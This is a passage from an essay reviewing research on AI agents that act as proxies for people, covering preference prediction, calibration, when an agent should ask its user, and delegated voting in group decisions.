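Unlike the stroke patient, her daughter can answer questions. Suppose the daughter lets an AI agent choose her electricity tariff, fill in surveys and vote on her behalf in her housing association. This agent is an AI proxy, as a P4 is, and much of the evidence from medicine applies to it. Its accuracy means little unless it is compared with a majority baseline and the daughter's own retest agreement. Its record of her will go out of date. Even if it correctly predicts how she would vote, she hasn't made the choice herself.

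An agent can ask the person it acts for when it is unsure, and many of its errors are reversible. If it picks the wrong tariff for her, for example, she can usually change it again. But it may make hundreds of small decisions a year, and asking about all of them would use up the time it was supposed to save her. It therefore has to decide when to ask, as well as predict her answer.

### Agents that people help to design

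One way to improve such an agent is to let the person help build it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK, using decisions about home energy. Participants first completed a survey about their values, personality, home and household, and a language model turned each person's answers into a written description. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description and added to it. They then responded to three energy scenarios and judged the agent's responses to the same scenarios. When the agent's responses differed substantially from the participant's, Fell used the participant's comments to update the description and ran the test again.

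Afterwards, ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But participants and their agents also answered questions about new scenarios separately. Some agents took the same side as their person throughout, and others almost never did. Fell gives no overall accuracy rate, which would mean little with so few people, but the errors followed a pattern. The agents never chose a neutral answer, as participants sometimes did, and their answers were more alike than the participants' were. Whenever an agent and its person took opposite sides on a proposal to slow down electric-car charging when renewable power was scarce, the agent was in favour and the person was against.

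The agents did best on questions where most participants agreed. Predicting the majority answer for everyone would also do well on those questions, so the personal descriptions may have contributed little.

Participants couldn't see any of this. They had seen only their own agent, mostly on scenarios where they had corrected it until it gave an acceptable answer. One agent kept supporting discounted energy for poorer households until its description stated that the participant preferred other kinds of help. The agent then opposed a similar discount in a new scenario, but the participant was neutral about it.

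Fell suggests that people also tend to accept general statements as personal ones, value things they helped to make, and like answers that make them look considerate, a combination Fell calls an "overtrust engine". Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. The agent may have helped them think about an unfamiliar subject, but their later agreement with it was partly due to its influence.

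The study had 12 participants and no retest, so it can't show how common overtrust is, and some mismatches may reflect people's own inconsistency. But inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain why all the disagreements about car charging went in the same direction.

### Learning from corrections and instructions

In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, Chan, Di and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of 88 crowd workers, who earn money by completing online tasks such as surveys. Each worker answered demographic questions and three surveys on subjects such as crime, healthcare costs and terrorism. After each survey, GPT-4o predicted the worker's answers, then received the real answers alongside its own so it could learn from its mistakes. It then predicted the answers to 43 new questions on a seven-point scale, filling in an answer for the worker only if it gave that answer a probability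 above 75%.

The twins answered 51% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points. Their hidden predictions on the questions they left to the workers had an average error of 1.47 points, so their lower confidence on those was justified. The average error over all questions was 1.22 points, which is a score of 0.80 on the distance measure. Two sets of random answers would score about 0.62. Chan and colleagues did not report a majority baseline or test twins that had received no corrections, so it is unclear how much the twins learned about individuals.

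These workers were more cautious than Fell's participants. About 61% said the twin's answers often matched theirs, but only 5.7% fully trusted it, and 42% wanted to monitor its decisions. They had answered the new questions themselves before seeing the twin's predictions, which may have made its errors easier to notice, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the workers' greater caution.

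A person's written description of their attitudes can also help a model predict their decisions, but not for everyone. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people to describe their attitude to privacy and decide whether phone apps should have access to data such as their location or photos. GPT-4o matched 66.5% of individual decisions without the descriptions and 70.4% with them. Its agreement with individual users ranged from 22% to 100%, and for some, the description made its predictions worse.

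Their results also show why wrongly granting access and wrongly refusing it need different weights. With the description, GPT-4o's wrong grants fell from 16.4% of cases to 10.4%, but its wrong refusals rose from 17.2% to 19.2%. That is an improvement if the user can correct a wrong refusal with one extra tap but can't make an app delete photos it has already copied.

### When is a question worth asking?

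Suppose the agent has a probability *p* of choosing what the daughter would choose, an error would cost her *L*, and asking her would cost *c* in time and interruption. If the agent acts without asking, its expected loss is the chance of an error times the cost of one. It should act without asking only if

(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*

Say the agent is 80% likely to be right, and a question costs her five minutes of attention:

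| Cost of an error | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes | 5 minutes | Ask |
| 10 minutes | 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes | 5 minutes | Act |

The agent would have to be more than 90% sure before acting on the first decision, but only 50% sure before acting on the second. A fixed threshold like the twins' 75% would be too low for the first and too high for the second.

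This rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general version, in which a language model estimates how much an answer would improve its decision and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The tests covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 comparisons.

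The simple rule assumes that the daughter's answer is always right. If there is a 10% chance that she misreads the question or answers carelessly, asking about the first decision still has an expected loss of five minutes from wrong answers. She also spends five minutes answering, so asking is no better than acting without her answer.

How much a question burdens her also depends on what else needs her attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that put questions to the same person. Each question can delay the others, so an agent needs to consider more than its own uncertainty when deciding when to ask. It may do better to search old records first, or to ask early and continue with other work while it waits. In simulated cases, a policy that accounted for these delays cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

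### Can the agent tell when it is likely to be wrong?

To apply the rule, the agent needs a trustworthy probability that it is right about each decision, not just its average accuracy. Suppose it faces 100 decisions, each error loses 30 minutes and asking takes five. It is 98% likely to be right about each of 50 decisions and 62% likely to be right about each of the others, so its average accuracy is 80%. If it used the average for every decision, it would always ask, which would take 500 minutes. If it could tell the two groups apart, it would ask about only the harder 50, and the expected total, including time lost to errors, would be 280 minutes.

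Overconfidence is more dangerous. When an error would waste 50 minutes, an agent that claims to be 95% sure will act, because it expects to lose 2.5 minutes on average. If it is actually right only 80% of the time, it will lose ten, twice what it would lose by asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), which applies the same reasoning to robot repairs, also stresses that the relevant probability is the agent's own accuracy. In its example, a robot should ask if its diagnoses are right 40% of the time but act if they are right 80% of the time.

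The crowd workers' twins were overconfident if we take their probabilities literally. Their average confidence on the questions they answered was 88.8%. If they had given exactly the right answer that often, their wrong answers would have had to be off by an average of 8.7 points to produce the overall error of 0.97, but the largest possible error on a seven-point scale is six.

A model's confidence can also reflect what most people would choose. In the study of app permissions, GPT-4o tended to be more confident about decisions that more users agreed on (a correlation of 0.51), while GPT-4.1's confidence was unrelated to users' agreement. An agent whose confidence reflects general agreement may never ask a person whose preferences are unusual.

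Even a model that reports its uncertainty may not act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) let models answer or skip factual questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty 100 times the reward for a correct answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models almost never skipped a question. Their scores improved when the researchers instead calculated whether to answer from the penalty and each model's stated confidence. Even then, on the hardest test with high penalties, all ten models would have done better by skipping every question. Newer models may be better at this, but developers should do this calculation outside the model and test the probabilities they use in it.

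An agent can keep checking its confidence as long as the person it acts for can answer questions. It could ask the daughter about a random one in 20 of the decisions it was confident enough to make alone. After 1,000 such decisions, it would have about 50 answers to show whether its confidence was justified and whether her views had changed. It should hide its prediction until she answers, because seeing it might sway her. In the app study, when users had disagreed with the model about whether to grant access, they sided with it 49% of the time after reading its reasons. Some had probably overlooked something, but others may have just gone along with the model.

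### Representing people in group decisions

An agent that votes needs to predict political choices, and there is some evidence that models can predict them better than a rule based on party loyalty. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used 8,719 choices by 267 Brazilians between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. They fine-tuned models on half of the participants and predicted the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and the next best 70.4%. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat a rule that always chose the policy of the candidate who shared the participant's politics.

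These models used only the new participants' demographic details and political orientation, so they were population predictors. They were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education, so they would represent those groups less well. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) argues that an agent must represent a citizen accurately enough before it can extend that citizen's participation.

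Another approach is to judge an agent by the group's decision. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative as one that leads to an outcome its person would value as much as the outcome of taking part themselves. The study used data from 2,290 people in the UK, who wrote opinions on political questions in small groups and then criticised a consensus statement drafted by an AI mediator. The researchers fine-tuned models to write these criticisms for people whose data they had left out of the training. When the models replaced one participant or the whole group, a separate model estimated that participants would value the revised statements about as much as those based on their own criticisms. The researchers did not ask the participants whether they felt represented.

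Judging an agent by outcomes can also hide bad representation of the person it acts for. The mediator seemed to ignore unusual criticisms, so a poor substitute for one person might barely change the outcome. An agent that casts the wrong vote in an election of 1,000 people misrepresents its person, even though the result will probably be the same. *DAO-AI* (2025) reports that an AI's votes matched the final decisions of online organisations about 93% of the time, although it wasn't modelled on any particular member.

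People have already used personal agents in public discussions. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where an agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and can then join debates without consulting the user again. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The higher similarity suggests that agents' opinions sometimes reflected the underlying model rather than the user, although only 33 opinions in the comparison came from topic interviews, and similarity does not directly measure accuracy.

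Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email pointed them to an action that might have misrepresented them. Yet only eight of 91 users ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but developers can't assume that a user who makes no corrections approves of what the agent does. It was also unclear whether users who revised an opinion were correcting a mistake or had changed their minds.

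Shared errors matter more in a vote than in separate household decisions. Suppose 450 of an association's 1,000 members support a plan and 550 oppose it. Every supporter's agent votes correctly, but 20% of the opponents' agents vote in favour. The plan passes by 560 votes to 440, even though 89% of the votes are correct. Each member would notice at most one wrong vote, and the rule for asking would not account for the changed result if it counted only each member's own loss.

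### Choices people should make themselves

A single vote rarely changes the result, so the expected loss from getting it wrong is usually tiny. An agent following the simple rule would almost never ask its user how to vote. That would defeat the purpose of voting, which is for members to decide.

We can add authorship to the rule as a separate cost, *A*, for leaving the person out. The agent should then act without asking only if

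(1 − *p*) × *L* + *A* < *c*

Greater accuracy reduces the first term but not *A*. If the daughter would mind being left out of a decision more than she would mind being asked, the agent should ask even if it is certain of her answer. She is likely to feel this way about a vote on selling the building, an apology to a friend or an offer of a new job. For most people, *A* will be close to zero when the decision is which train seat to choose.

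People seem to care about making their own decisions. Fell's participants initially wanted agents that would advise them and act only with permission. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which people delegated their decisions in a group game, and most said afterwards that they would prefer to play themselves. The review suggests that unequal winnings may partly explain this preference, so wanting to make their own decisions may not have been the only reason.

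But asking more often doesn't always protect authorship. If the agent sends the daughter 30 requests a day, she may approve them all without reading them. She would have more control if she gave it standing permission for minor decisions and thought carefully about the important ones. She could also let it vote when she would otherwise miss a meeting. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) found in simulations that repeated voting was fairer when models stood in for absent voters, using preferences learned from their past votes.

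Before giving such permission, she should see the agent's error rate on questions nobody used to improve it. The permission should also expire. She might let the agent choose her tariffs for a year, and then it should ask her whether to continue.
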